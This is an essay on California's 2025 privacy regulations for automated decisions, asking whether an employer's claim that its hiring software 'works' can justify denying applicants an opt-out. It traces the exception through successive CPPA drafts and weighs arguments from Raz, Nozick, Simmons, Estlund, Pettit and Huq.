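# Can a certificate that an AI system works replace a person's right to refuse its decisions?

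## How a quality test came to replace a right to refuse

An automated decision is one that software makes about a person without any human taking a real part. For example, a bank's software might refuse a loan, or a college's software might reject an application. From 1 January 2027, people in California will have a legal right to opt out of many such decisions and have them made some other way. Under one exception, a business does not have to offer an opt-out from certain decisions about work and education if its system works for the business's purpose and does not unlawfully discriminate.

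Suppose a woman applies online for a warehouse job. She reads on the application page that software will score her answers and decide whether she advances. She asks the employer to have a person decide instead. The employer replies that it doesn't owe her a human decision because the software works. If the software does work and doesn't unlawfully discriminate, the employer is legally correct.

She never agreed to the software, and she can avoid it only by giving up the job. Her request was about her own case, but the employer's answer is about the software's record with applicants in general. That answer is a justification, which means a showing that an arrangement is good or beneficial. Legitimacy is the entitlement to decide for others, and a beneficial arrangement may lack it. For example, a stranger who repaints your shabby fence has improved it but had no right to touch it. Much of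 the dispute over California's exception is about whether a good enough justification can ever supply legitimacy, and the rest is about how good the justification is.

### Consent, refusal, explanation and appeal

The law can protect a decision subject (the person whom a decision concerns) in several ways, which people often confuse. If it requires her individual consent, the business may not use the system until she gives permission, which counts only if she knows what the business proposes and has a real chance to say no. If it gives her a right to refuse, also called an opt-out or exit right, the business may use the system unless she objects, in which case it must reach its decision without the system. A person who ignores the notice has neither consented nor refused, so the business may go ahead under a right to refuse but not under a consent requirement.

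An explanation does not by itself change a decision, though it may show a person a mistake worth contesting. A human appeal can change the decision, because someone with authority over it reviews it. But even a successful appeal comes after the software has processed her data and scored her, which refusal would have prevented.

The California Privacy Protection Agency (CPPA), a regulator that voters created in November 2020, based its rules on refusal, explanation and appeal, and did not require consent. Under section 7221 of the CPPA's *California Consumer Privacy Act Regulations*, a business that uses automated decisionmaking technology (ADMT) for a "significant decision" must let people opt out unless an exception applies. These are decisions to provide or deny financial services, housing, education, work or healthcare. The business must offer at least two ways to opt out and may not require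 anyone to open an account to do so. If a person opts out before the software has processed her data, the business must not begin, and if she opts out later, it must stop within 15 business days. Consent comes up only after an opt-out, when the business must wait 12 months before asking her to consent to the same system.

### Who vouches for the system

Assurance is any evidence offered to others that a system meets a stated standard, and its worth depends a good deal on who offers it. A system's owner knows it best but also has the most to gain from a good report. An outsider paid by the owner is somewhat more independent but wants to keep the client. A public authority doesn't have that conflict of interest and may be able to compel answers, but it can examine only a limited number of systems closely. Any of them may audit a system, which means examining it against a standard. Certification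 is a narrower form of assurance, in which an authorised body formally states that a system has met the standard.

California's regulations go furthest towards independent assurance in the neighbouring field of cybersecurity. Businesses whose handling of personal data poses a significant security risk must undergo a yearly cybersecurity audit, and one section of the regulations covers the audit's thoroughness and independence. The auditor may be an employee, but according to the CPPA's *Final Statement of Reasons and Updated Informative Digest*, an executive must declare under penalty of perjury that the business has not tried to influence the auditor's decisions. The agency calls this declaration a certification, although the business signs it. The regulations also provide for audits by the agency.

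The article on automated decisions does not similarly require a hiring system to be audited. So in the warehouse case, only the owner vouches for the system, unless the agency decides to check it.

### From having checked to being right

The exception took its present form in about a year and a half. The CPPA's *Draft Automated Decisionmaking Technology Regulations* (2023), an informal text from that December, had no such exception. Apart from uses for security, fraud prevention and physical safety, a business could deny an opt-out under that draft only if it needed the software to supply something the person had asked for and had no reasonable alternative. The agency would presume that an alternative existed if others in the same or a similar industry had done the job another way.

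The business could rebut the presumption by showing that the alternative would be futile, impose extreme hardship, or yield a service less "valid, reliable, and fair". The agency's example of futility was a firm that had to screen thousands of résumés within a few hours to fill jobs the same day. The business had to document its reasoning and give it to the agency within five business days of a request. Its public notice also had to disclose whether anyone had evaluated the system for validity, reliability and fairness, and with what result.

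In 2023, a system's quality mattered only as one way for a business to show that no other method was adequate. The draft that the CPPA (2024) put before its board in March 2024 made quality a separate ground for withholding the opt-out. A business could now withhold it from people applying for a job or a course if the software was necessary to assess their ability and the business used it only for that purpose. The business also had to have evaluated the system to ensure that it "works as intended" and does not discriminate, and to have put policies, procedures and training in place to the same end. A business that bought its software could review the seller's evaluation instead of conducting its own. Similar terms applied to allocating work, setting pay and monitoring workers and students.

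The CPPA's *Fact Sheet Draft Automated Decisionmaking Technology (ADMT) Regulations* called this the "evaluation exception", a name that still fits although the evaluation has since been dropped. On 8 March the board voted 3–2 for further edits and did not yet start formal rulemaking, according to the National Law Review's *CPPA Board Holds Meeting on Revised Draft Regulations for Risk Assessment* (2024).

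The CPPA's formal proposal, *Proposed Text (CCPA Updates, Cyber, Risk, ADMT, and Insurance Regulations)* (2024), followed on 22 November 2024 and kept the exception in nearly the same words. The CPPA's *Initial Statement of Reasons* (2024) cites commenters who had pointed out that an opt-out might be unworkable in some settings, again using the example of same-day hiring. According to the statement, the evaluation and safeguards would protect people who could not opt out against bad deployment and discrimination. The exception was wider than this rationale, since it covered every hire, not only same-day ones. Still, under the 2024 proposal, applicants lost the power to refuse and in return somebody had to examine the system.

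On 9 May 2025 the agency published a revised text, which its board adopted on 24 July. The revision removed the evaluation, policies, procedures and training from the exception, along with the requirement that the software be necessary. The business must still use the system solely to assess a person's ability to perform, or solely to allocate work or pay. The only other condition left in the CPPA regulations is that the system "works for the business's purpose and does not unlawfully discriminate based upon protected characteristics".

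The CPPA said it changed the standard to simplify implementation. It wrote that the new standard is flexible enough for many situations and industries, and reduces the steps a business must take to qualify. It said that dropping the necessity requirement was meant to help businesses by "making it easier for them to qualify for this exception". It did not argue in either passage that testing had proved useless. The same revision removed a separate duty to evaluate systems that identify or profile people by their faces, voices or bodies. Consumer Reports (2025), a consumer organisation, asked the agency to restore that duty.

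The change can be read as making the exception stricter. The 2024 wording set conditions on what a business had done, so an employer that evaluated its software carefully, wrongly concluded that it worked, and trained its staff could arguably keep the exception while the software went on rejecting the wrong people. (An evaluation "to ensure" that a system works could also be read as one that has to succeed, but the more natural reading is that the business had to check.) The final wording requires that the system actually work. If it does not, the employer never had the exception, however conscientious it was, and it wrongly denied an opt-out to everyone it screened.

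But an employer qualifies for the same exception without testing its software, keeping a file or using an evaluator, as long as the software works. Section 7221 also leaves open who must prove in a dispute that the software works, whereas the 2023 draft put that burden on the business.

The stricter reading matters only once somebody examines the employer's claim. Anyone may file a sworn complaint with the agency, but the CPPA regulations require it to state the facts that support each alleged violation. An applicant who has seen only her own rejection knows little about how the software performs on other applicants. The agency can also open an investigation on its own. Until it does, the weaker reading probably describes most people's experience better. A prudent employer will test the software anyway, since a mistake would put it in breach, but the exception no longer depends on testing.

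The second half of the condition adds little, because employers must avoid unlawful discrimination whether or not they use the exception. The agency added the word "unlawfully" for clarity and consistency with existing law. As a result, an employer can keep the exception even if results differ between groups, as long as discrimination law permits the difference. In substance, the applicant loses the power to refuse in exchange for software that works for the employer.

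### What the applicant keeps

The evaluation exception covers admission, hiring, and the allocation of work and pay. An employer that uses software to demote people, or a lender that uses it to refuse loans, cannot rely on this exception. They can instead use the human appeal exception, which applies to any significant decision. To qualify, a business must designate a reviewer who knows how to interpret the system's output, considers whatever the person appealing submits, and has authority to change the decision. Appealing must be easy and take few steps.

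An employer that hires by software can therefore offer an opt-out or an appeal, or offer neither and rely on the software working. If it doesn't let the warehouse applicant opt out, it doesn't have to offer an appeal instead.

A business can also avoid these rules by involving a person in the decision. Technology counts as ADMT only if it replaces or substantially replaces human decisionmaking, which means that the business uses the output without human involvement. Under the CPPA regulations, a human reviewer must know how to interpret and use the output, must review and analyse it along with any other relevant information, and must have the authority to make or change the decision. The rules therefore don't apply if a recruiter reads the score, studies the application and is free to overrule the software, but they do apply if the recruiter just clicks "reject" whenever the software recommends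 it. The November 2024 proposal also covered software whose score a human reviewer used as a primary factor. The agency narrowed the definition to concentrate, for now, on uses without any human involvement, which it regarded as riskier.

The warehouse applicant still has a right to information. By the time the employer collects her data, it must give her a notice that states the specific purpose of the software, explains in plain language how it uses her data to reach a decision, and names the exception on which the employer relies. The employer need not include any evidence that the software works, and it may leave out trade secrets. Under the 2023 draft, she would at least have learned whether anyone had evaluated the system. Later she can ask for an explanation of the software's logic, the outcome in her case and how the software's output affected that outcome, though the employer may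 again leave out trade secrets.

The employer must also carry out a risk assessment, which weighs the risks to people's privacy against the benefits to them, the business and the public. The employer records its planned safeguards and the software's logic, including its assumptions and limitations. This assessment is the closest thing left to a compulsory check, but it doesn't require testing. Policies to ensure that the software works and does not unlawfully discriminate are only among the safeguards that a business "may consider". The November 2024 proposal would have required businesses to record their evaluations in the assessment, but the CPPA removed that duty too, again to simplify implementation.

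An executive must attest to the agency, under penalty of perjury, that the assessment took place. If the agency or the state's attorney general demands the full report, the business must hand it over within 30 days.

Businesses already using ADMT for significant decisions must comply with the notice and opt-out rules by 1 January 2027. If a system was in use before the regulations took effect at the start of 2026, its risk assessment is not due until 31 December 2027. An employer with an older hiring system can therefore rely on the exception for almost a year before it has to assess the system's risks.

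Many employers will be exempt because they are too small to meet any of the rules' three thresholds. Zweifel-Keegan (2026), in *A view from DC*, a column for the privacy professionals' association IAPP, lists these as roughly $28 million in yearly revenue, personal information on 100,000 consumers or households, or more than half of revenue from selling or sharing such information. Colorado's law on automated decisions starts on the same day and has no such exclusion. But Zweifel-Keegan notes that California goes further by requiring an opt-out or a human appeal, so the evaluation exception narrows a right that is unusually generous.

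### What "works as intended" leaves open

The 2024 drafts used the phrase "works as intended for the business's proposed use", which the final text changed to "works for the business's purpose". Either standard is harder to test than it sounds, because someone must first decide whose intention counts, which measure applies, what the system has to beat and how long a good result stays valid.

The business decides what the software is intended to do. A warehouse might want people who pack quickly, or people who make few mistakes, and software that works well for one aim may work badly for the other. But the exception covers only the assessment of ability to perform. Under the CPPA regulations, "performance at work" does not include a person's union membership, interest in unionising, or interest in looking for other jobs. Software that screened out likely union members would therefore fall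 outside the exception, however well it did so.

The seller may have built the product for a third purpose, with other jobs and other applicants in mind. The CPPA recognised this problem in 2024, when it explained the proposed duty to evaluate face and body profiling. It expected businesses to consider their own industry and the populations and places in which they would use the technology. The applicant shares none of these purposes, because she wants the employer to notice her if she is able.

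The choice of measure matters just as much. Suppose the warehouse has 100 vacancies and 1,000 applicants, of whom 100 would do the job well. The software accepts 100 people, and 60 of them are good workers. That is a success rate of 60 per cent, compared with 10 per cent if the employer had chosen at random. The software has also classified 92 per cent of the applicants correctly, counting the 60 good workers it accepted and the 860 unsuitable people it rejected, but a program that rejected everybody would have scored 90 per cent. And it has turned away 40 of the 100 able applicants. All these figures describe the same software, and section 7221 does not specify which of them decides whether it works. An able applicant cares about the last figure, which is also the hardest for the employer to obtain because it never sees the people it rejects at work.

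Whether finding 60 out of 100 able applicants is good depends on the alternative. If experienced recruiters would have found 75, a woman who asks for a human decision is asking for the better method, and the employer is refusing it because the worse one works. If recruiters would have found only 30, an able applicant who opted out would be harming her own chances. The CPPA's 2023 draft let a business point out that the alternative method would be less valid, reliable and fair. The final condition requires no such comparison, so an employer could claim that its software works because it does better than choosing applicants at random.

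A score that once predicted good work may stop doing so if the job changes or a different sort of person starts to apply. Section 7221 does not say how often an employer must check for this, although the agency set intervals elsewhere in the regulations. The cybersecurity audit is yearly, and a business must review its risk assessment at least every three years and update it within 45 days of a material change. The verb in Section 7221 is in the present tense, though, which most naturally means that the software must work when it scores the applicant. On that reading, an employer whose software worked in January but no longer works in June has lost the exception, perhaps without knowing it, and owes applicants an opt-out or an appeal.

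## The case that proven quality is enough

An employer that relies on California's evaluation exception has only one answer for an applicant who wants a person to decide, which is that the software works. Several philosophers and lawyers have made arguments under which this answer could be enough, provided that the system is good and someone has established that it is. Few of them had hiring software in mind, so their arguments may not fully apply to it.

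The case for relying on proven quality begins with doubts about consent. If the permission a person gives means little, she seems to lose little when a test of quality replaces it.

### The limits of consent

In the United States, an organisation typically posts a privacy notice and treats everyone who doesn't object as having agreed to it. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires a positive act, such as ticking a box. Solove (2024), in *Murky Consent*, argues that both methods mostly produce fictitious consent. One reason is that there is too much to read. He cites a 2008 study by McDonald and Cranor, which found that privacy notices averaged 2,514 words and would take about 201 hours a year to read. By 2018, the notices of the twenty most-used apps averaged 3,964 words. Simpler notices don't seem to help much. When the legal scholar Omri Ben-Shahar and his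 team tested simplified versions, readers understood them no better.

Even a patient reader would lack the expertise to judge the risks. Solove has studied privacy for more than 25 years and still can't confidently decide whether to use a smart doorbell. To decide properly, he would have to question a company's engineers and examine its contracts, algorithms and training data, then do the same for thousands of other companies.

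Machine learning, in which software derives its own rules from data, makes this harder. European law requires consent to be specific and informed. But as Giannopoulou (2020) points out in *Algorithmic systems*, the organisation that processes the data may be unable to foresee what the model will do with it, and therefore unable to tell the people whose consent it needs.

The philosopher Onora O'Neill raises a more basic objection in *Informed Consent and Genetic Information* (2001). She argues that consent provides only limited justification, because people consent to a proposal under a particular description. Someone who agrees to "a blood test" has not thereby agreed to "a test that may reveal who my father is", even if they are the same test. Similarly, an applicant who agrees to let software score her answers may not have agreed to let it score how long she hesitates. A longer description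 would cover more of what the software does but could never cover everything.

Manson and O'Neill, in *Rethinking informed consent in bioethics*, conclude that consent can't be fully specific and that more specific consent is not always ethically better. They regard consent as a way of waiving particular rights and obligations for a limited purpose. For example, a patient who agrees to an operation waives her right not to be cut, but only for that surgeon and that operation. Her other protections, such as the rules against deceit and negligence, stay in force whether or not she has thought about them. On this view, consent depends on a background of decent conduct that it can't create.

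This argument shifts attention from what the person understood to how the institution behaves. An applicant can't inspect a scoring model, but she may be able to find out whether the people who run it are honest, competent, and have a good record. O'Neill, in *Autonomy and Trust in Bioethics*, considers audit and openness as ways to make institutions more trustworthy. Defenders of assurance can use this idea to argue that asking each person for permission adds little if an institution has earned trust. O'Neill doesn't go that far. She keeps informed consent as a safeguard against coercion and deception. She is also wary of audit, though whether audits are reliable is a separate question.

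Trust may also create new duties towards the individual. Kim and Routledge (2021), in *Why a Right to an Explanation of Algorithmic Decision-Making Should Exist*, build on O'Neill's work. They argue that a company asks for people's trust when it asks them to accept a system whose behaviour it can't fully predict. People can reasonably give that trust only if the company is ready to account for itself afterwards. It therefore owes an explanation to anyone it harms, and an update to anyone who asks how it has used her data. In their example, a married couple applied for the Apple Card, a credit card, in 2019. The husband received a credit limit twenty times his wife's, although they filed joint tax returns and she had the better credit score. A customer service representative blamed the algorithm. On Kim and Routledge's account, the company owed her a specific explanation, and a general assurance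 that the system ignored gender wouldn't have been enough.

Solove also stops short of abandoning consent. He had already noted in *Privacy Self-Management and the Consent Dilemma* (2013) that the obvious alternative, paternalistic rules, denies people's freedom even more directly. In *Murky Consent*, he proposes letting doubtful consent authorise only a weak and restricted use of data, and adding duties such as loyalty and the avoidance of unreasonable risk.

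The evidence against consent is also weaker as evidence against a right to refuse. It shows that a click is poor authorisation, but a refusal doesn't authorise anything. Solove observes that a person can easily refuse every request for consent, while weighing each one on its merits is very hard. The warehouse applicant doesn't need to understand how the software works to know that she would rather have a person decide. She can't easily know whether a human decision would serve her better, though, and a defender of assurance will say that this is what matters.

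### Raz on serving people's own reasons

In *The Problem of Authority*, the legal philosopher Joseph Raz asks what could justify subjecting one person's will to another's. His answer, which he called the service conception, centers on how well an authority serves the people subject to it and doesn't require their consent. It starts from the reasons people already have. A driver, for example, has reason to avoid collisions even without traffic rules. Traffic rules should be based on such reasons, and if they are good, she will avoid more collisions by following them than by judging for herself what is safe at each junction.

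Raz's normal justification thesis generalises the example. To show that a party has authority over a person, one normally has to show that she would comply better with the reasons that apply to her by accepting its directives as binding than by trying to act on those reasons directly. She should then let the directive replace her own weighing of those reasons, because counting it as just one more consideration would bring back the errors it was supposed to avoid.

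Raz's thesis applies most easily to a scoring system that helps a person with an aim of her own. Suppose a borrower wants to avoid debts she can't repay, and a lender's software predicts better than she does which debts those are. She would avoid them more reliably if she accepted the software's limit, so the thesis gives her a reason to defer to it.

The warehouse applicant is in a different position, because the software guides the employer's hiring, not her own decisions. If it is accurate, the thesis may show that the recruiter should defer to it, since the recruiter's aim is to find good workers. To extend the argument to the applicant, a defender of the software has to appeal to reasons she shares. Perhaps she has reason to want jobs to go to people who can do them, and to want the selection free of favouritism. These reasons may well require her to accept the result of a good procedure,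 but it's less clear that they entitle this employer to choose the procedure despite her objection.

Raz also thought that authority varies from person to person. He suggested that a government may have authority over most people about the safety of medicines, but not over a pharmacologist who knows more than its officials. By the same logic, evidence that a system serves applicants well on average does not establish that it serves a particular applicant well.

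The normal justification thesis is only one of Raz's conditions for authority. His independence condition limits authority to matters on which it is better to act on the right reasons than to decide for oneself. A program might choose a better husband for a woman than she would, but that wouldn't give it any authority over whom she marries, because it matters more that she decides for herself.

Defenders of assurance can reply that hiring is different because the applicant never got to decide whom to employ, so she loses no control over her life when software makes that decision instead of a recruiter. Students don't choose whether a teacher or a machine marks a multiple-choice paper, and few people think this threatens their independence. The reply is fairly strong for a routine test of skill, but weaker if the software analyses her voice or face, since how she presents herself is much more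 plausibly hers to decide.

Raz added that people must be able to know that an authority meets his conditions, because otherwise they could follow a good authority only by luck. Some philosophers still think he asked the wrong question about political power. *Legitimacy Democracy and Razian Authority* argues that his normal justification thesis does not correctly identify when a democratic authority is legitimate.

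### Fair risks and hypothetical agreement

An automated decision exposes a person to the risk that the system will misjudge her. The Swedish philosopher Sven Ove Hansson, in *Ethical Criteria of Risk Acceptance* (2003), starts from the view that everyone has a prima facie right that others not expose them to risk. A prima facie right holds unless something outweighs it. If this right were absolute, nobody could drive a car, since every driver puts other people in some danger. Hansson proposes that others may override the right if a person's exposure is part of an equitable social system of risk-taking that works to her advantage. Road traffic can meet this test, because drivers endanger one another and all gain from being able to travel.

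The criterion is stricter than ordinary cost-benefit analysis, which adds up gains and losses across a population. Under Hansson's rule, savings for the employer can't compensate a rejected applicant; the practice has to benefit her too. Accurate screening could do that if, over her working life, it got her suitable jobs faster than recruiters would. But if many employers used software that misread people like her, she would bear the risk repeatedly and never get the benefit.

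In *The Ethics of Risk* (2013), Hansson strengthened the criterion by requiring, among other things, that the person have as much influence over her exposure as everyone in her position could have without losing the benefits that justify the risk. This restores some room for refusal. If an employer could offer every applicant a human decision and still fill its vacancies well, its software would not justify withholding that offer. A firm that had to screen thousands of résumés within hours, as in the CPPA's example, would have a better case for withholding it.

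Someone might still ask why a benefit the applicant never requested should bind her. A traditional answer is hypothetical consent, meaning that she would have agreed to it in suitable circumstances. If people had to choose a hiring method for everyone before they knew their own abilities or how software would score them, they would probably choose the method that made the fewest mistakes, as long as it was fair. If that method is software, the argument goes, a person who now objects is rejecting terms she would have accepted when she had no stake in the result.

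The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin objected to this kind of argument in *The Original Position* (1973), an essay on John Rawls's theory of justice. He wrote that a hypothetical contract is no contract at all. Suppose I own a painting and would have sold it to you for $100 on Monday because I didn't know it was valuable. You didn't ask, and on Tuesday I learn what it is worth. You can't make me sell it for $100 on Wednesday on the ground that I would have agreed on Monday.

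The best reply accepts that hypothetical consent doesn't bind anyone as a promise would. Hypothetical consent is meant to show that the terms are fair to each person, and that fairness then has to be the reason to accept them. Dworkin himself left room for this kind of argument. Doctors also act on hypothetical consent when they operate on an unconscious accident victim who would want to live. She hasn't promised them anything, but what she would want clearly matters.

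But doctors rely on what the patient would say because they can't ask her. If she wakes up and competently refuses, they have to stop. The warehouse applicant can be asked, and she has already refused. A defender of the software therefore has to explain why her imagined agreement should outweigh her actual refusal, perhaps because refusals burden other applicants. Without such an explanation, hypothetical consent can help justify the arrangement but does not make it legitimate.

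### Nozick on procedures that people may resist

Robert Nozick's *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) comes closer to the applicant's complaint, because it gives a person a right against bad procedures and suggests when that right ends. In chapter 5, Nozick imagines a society without a state, where people enforce their own rights or hire agencies to do so. If your neighbour there accuses you of theft and proposes to try you by a method of his own, may you stop him?

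Nozick argues that someone who punishes a person without good grounds for believing in her guilt does wrong, even if she later turns out to be guilty, because he risks violating an innocent person's rights. You may therefore resist a procedure that you conscientiously find unreliable or unfair, or one whose reliability and fairness nobody has made known to you. You may also appoint an agency to resist on your behalf. These grounds lapse once the procedure has been shown to be reliable and fair, even if you would still prefer another one.

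Nozick's argument protects people from bad procedures, whether human or automated, as fraud detection in Michigan shows. In October 2013 the state introduced a system called MiDAS to handle claims for unemployment benefit, and state law imposed heavy penalties for fraud. According to Psyche's *When a machine does you wrong, what should you do*, MiDAS labelled 40,195 claims as fraudulent between 2013 and 2015, and about 85 per cent of those labels were false. The agency's revenues meanwhile rose from $3 million to $69 million. A claimant would surely have been entitled to resist the system's decisions. Nozick's argument would also have let her resist the officials who worked with the system, because they wrongly found fraud in about 44 per cent of cases over the same period.

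Nozick's argument fits hiring less well. A false finding of fraud takes money from someone who has a right to keep it, but in his libertarian theory nobody has a right to be hired, so an employer could choose applicants at random. The argument extends to the warehouse only if applicants are entitled to fair consideration. Discrimination law already assumes a similar entitlement, though Nozick would probably have rejected it.

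If we grant the addition, a lot depends on what counts as showing that a procedure is reliable. California's final rule requires only that the software work. Nozick requires more, since he allows people to resist a reliable procedure if nobody has made its reliability known. The 2024 drafts came closer to his standard by requiring an evaluation, but employers could still have kept the results to themselves. An applicant who learns only which legal exception the employer is using still has no evidence about the software.

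It also matters who has to be convinced that the system works. If only the employer has to be convinced, the party that gains from the procedure also approves it, and the protection is nearly worthless. But if every applicant has to be convinced, anyone can keep her right to refuse by remaining sceptical, and the quality test becomes in effect an opt-out.

A workable standard probably lies in between. The employer could publish evidence that would satisfy a conscientious person who understood it, and let people appoint someone competent to examine it for them. The evidence would have to include error rates, the populations tested, and a comparison with human recruiters. In Nozick's story, the strongest protective agency comes to judge which procedures others may use on its clients, and this is one of the steps by which it becomes a state. So his argument leads towards a judge whom neither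 the employer nor the applicant controls, although it doesn't settle how such a judge gets the right to decide.

### A right to a better machine

Aziz Huq, a law professor at the University of Chicago, has made the fullest legal case for replacing a right to refuse machines with a right to good ones. *A Right to a Human Decision* (Huq, 2020) examines four possible grounds for a right to a human decision. Human decisions might be more accurate, let people take part and give their reasons, rest on better reasoning about the individual case, or benefit society, for instance by limiting the power of large organisations. Huq concludes that none of these grounds supports a general right.

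On accuracy, he argues that a machine will often make fewer mistakes than a person when either could do the job. In 2018, the city of Flint, Michigan, stopped using a machine-learning tool for finding defective water pipes after pressure from residents. People made the decisions instead, and they found defective pipes at a far lower rate. On participation and dignity, he doubts that people always fare better in front of another person. An official who sees hundreds of claimants may judge each one hastily or dislike some of them. Some people may prefer a machine that doesn't judge them in that way.

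Huq instead proposes a "right to a well-calibrated machine decision", which would cover due process, privacy and equality. At a minimum, the tool must not rely on flawed training data and must meet common industry standards of performance. Relying on industry standards is a weak point, because those standards can be low.

Defenders of California's exception might also find the limits of his proposal inconvenient. He confines his argument to decisions by the state. He would rule out machines for ethical judgements and for decisions where no measurable outcome properly captures what the decision is about. If there is no good measure of how well people do a job, he writes, employers should not use machines to evaluate them. The warehouse would therefore have to show that it could measure good work before claiming that its software predicted it.

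Huq also wants someone to check the systems. In 2020 he described the right as one that courts could enforce, but in the later Psyche essay he prefers compulsory audits or an ombudsman, a public official who investigates complaints, to individual lawsuits. One reason he gives is that adding human review to even a simple statistical tool tends to increase errors. Another is that a right of individual appeal would probably favour the well-off. When the International Baccalaureate, a school-leaving qualification, used data to estimate grades for 175,000 students in 2020, students could not appeal against the predicted part of a grade. Huq expects that if they could have, families with more money and know-how would have been more likely to do so. A regulator can look at everyone's results, including those of people who would never complain. It can check how often the tool fails, whether the failures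 fall on vulnerable groups, and whether the designers could have done better with the best available technology.

*AI, Algorithms, and Awful Humans* (Solove and Matsumi, 2023) argues that bad human decisions do not justify replacing humans with machines, because decisions about people involve special emotional and moral considerations that comparisons between the two leave out. One of Huq's own examples gives this objection some support. An automated background check wrongly flagged Catherine Taylor, an Arkansas woman, who was then denied federal housing assistance. The mistake was discovered only because one conscientious person looked into it. Huq can answer that a better system would not have made the mistake, but that would have been little help to Taylor at the time.

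In *A Right to a Better Decision* (The Regulatory Review, 2024), Cary Coglianese, who directs a programme on regulation at the University of Pennsylvania, endorses Huq's conclusion. He wants governments to design their tools thoughtfully, test and validate them, and audit them repeatedly. He also predicts that people may one day demand a right to machine decisions. As evidence that people can like automation, he cites eBay's automated tool for settling disputes, whose users are more inclined to return to the site than customers who never had a dispute. This is encouraging, but using eBay is optional, whereas a person who needs a benefit or a licence usually has to deal with the government.

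Supporters of automated government also compare algorithms with measuring instruments. An official who fines a business for storing food at the wrong temperature must show that the thermometer is accurate, but doesn't have to explain how it works. On this view, an agency could defend an algorithm by showing that it had been properly validated. The comparison is useful, but an algorithm's predictions can be harder to check than a thermometer's readings. Anyone who doubts a thermometer can compare it with a second one, but there is no equally simple way to check a prediction that a rejected applicant would have done the job badly.

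### Certification and its poor record

Certification is one way to organise these checks. In *Enslaving the Algorithm*, the legal scholars Edwards and Veale (2018) share Huq's doubt that individual rights are enough. They note that few people use their existing right to see the data that organisations hold about them. Even a rejected person who obtains an explanation might be unable to detect discrimination, which often shows up only in a comparison of many people's results.

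The GDPR encourages voluntary certification, and Edwards and Veale describe two forms it could take. A certifier could certify the software, either by setting rules for how developers build it or by testing its results. Or it could certify the whole decision-making process that uses the software, including the people involved. The difference matters because good software can produce bad decisions if an employer uses it for the wrong job or ignores its warnings. Standards could also vary by sector, so that a certificate for tax-fraud detection would have different requirements from one for allocating housing.

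In *Slave to the Algorithm?*, Edwards and Veale are much less hopeful about who would do the certifying. They say that privacy seals, which companies display to show that they handle data properly, have a bad track record. A private scheme depends on its members' fees. If it punishes members severely, they may leave, perhaps for a less demanding competitor, so it has a reason to be lenient, which makes its seal a less reliable sign of quality. There is also little proof that people see seals as signs of trustworthiness.

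Edwards and Veale's main example is Safe Harbor, an agreement that let American companies receive personal data from the European Union if they promised to meet certain privacy standards. Many relied on a seal from TrustE, one of the largest certification schemes. By 2000, the legal scholar Andrew Charlesworth had documented that TrustE habitually overlooked serious breaches by its members or imposed trivial penalties. The Court of Justice of the European Union struck down Safe Harbor in 2015, after revelations about American state surveillance. Edwards and Veale still think certification is worth trying, but they would use it alongside individual rights and let independent organisations bring complaints on behalf of the people affected.

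## The case that quality cannot replace refusal

Honest and thorough certifiers would avoid the leniency that Edwards and Veale found in privacy seals, but the warehouse applicant could still object that the employer has no right to make her submit to its software. Even a perfect certificate would show only that the software chooses workers well. Several philosophers have argued that skill at deciding can't by itself give anyone such a right. Most of them were writing about governments, so their arguments need some adjustment before they apply to employers.

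### Good businesses and unwilling customers

In *Justification and Legitimacy*, the political philosopher Simmons (1999) treats justifying the state as an answer to anarchists, who think that any state is immoral or worse than having none. This requires showing that some achievable kind of state is morally acceptable and that people have good reason to prefer it to living without one. Legitimacy is a right that a state holds against a particular person to impose duties on her, to have her obey, and to force her if she doesn't. Following John Locke, Simmons thinks this right depends on what has actually happened between the state and that person, above all on whether she consented, so a state may be legitimate for one resident and not for her neighbour.

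Simmons compares the state with a business. A company may be efficient, generous and useful, and treat its willing customers impeccably, but that doesn't give it a right to have you as a customer. For example, nobody has to buy a policy from an insurer just because it is charitable and good value.

Simmons also argues that an institution may defend itself against people who try to undermine it, but that someone who merely declines to take part isn't doing that. Even if the institution would collapse without unwilling people, he concludes, it has no right to force them to join. On his view, a firm that found opt-outs unworkable in same-day hiring would still need some other argument to override a refusal.

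Simmons argues that a justified state is good on balance, and so may still treat some people badly. This is his reply to the objection that the distinction is artificial because a state's moral quality largely consists in how it treats its subjects. Even if a state benefited everybody, nobody would have asked for the benefits, and we don't usually think that doing people unrequested favours entitles anyone to command them. Similarly, hiring software that is good on balance may still turn away an able applicant.

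Immanuel Kant argued instead that people can't enjoy their rights without a common legal order, so everyone has a duty to join one. Kant therefore bases the state's authority on the need for a state, while Locke bases it on consent. Simmons objects that Kant's argument doesn't explain why one person who stays out injures others who are already secure, or why she must obey the particular state she happens to live in. Kant may still be right about states, but his argument is hard to extend to the warehouse, because nobody's rights depend on whether it scores applicants by machine.

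Simmons requires actual consent, which hardly any existing state has from its residents, and he accepts that most states therefore lack legitimacy in his sense. Anyone who thinks a court may try a person who never agreed to its authority has to reject part of his theory. An employer also differs from a state because it doesn't command applicants or use force against them. His argument still supports the conclusion that evidence of good software doesn't by itself establish a right to use it on someone.

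### Knowing better and being in charge

David Estlund makes a similar point in *Democratic Authority* (2008), where he calls inferring authority from expertise the "expert/boss fallacy". Your sister may know better than you what you should eat, but she can't order you to eat it. Estlund is arguing against rule by the wise. He thinks authority has to be justifiable from every reasonable point of view, and even if some people would govern better than an elected government, reasonable citizens could disagree about who those people are. People can similarly disagree about who should define what it means for hiring software to work well.

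In *Just cause you're smarter than me doesn't give you a right*, Himma raises the objection against Raz's view that authority comes from helping people act on their own reasons. He rejects that view both as an account of when a person has practical reason to accept an authority and as an account of when a legal system is morally legitimate.

Estlund accepts that a refusal can be void if it was wrong to refuse. Suppose a plane crashes and a flight attendant starts directing the survivors to help the injured. A passenger who refuses to follow her directions is still bound by them, because it was wrong of him to refuse. Her competence matters, but so do the emergency and his duty to help. A defender of hiring software would have to show that refusing it would be comparably wrong, for example because other applicants would be seriously harmed if one of them insisted on a recruiter. That seems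 unlikely for an ordinary warehouse vacancy.

The Irish philosopher Philip Pettit gives a different account of what is wrong with depending on someone else's good decisions. In *Republicanism* (1997), he argues that a person is free only if nobody dominates her. One party dominates another if it can interfere in her choices arbitrarily, meaning that nothing forces it to take her interests into account. His standard example is a slave with a kind master. The master never beats the slave or stops him from going where he likes, but the slave is still unfree, because the master could start tomorrow and the slave has to keep the master's favor.

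A certificate of quality is rather like evidence of the master's kindness. It shows that the employer has used its power well so far, but the applicant also needs some control over how the employer uses it in the future. California's exception gives her very little control, since the employer can change what it tests for without asking anyone.

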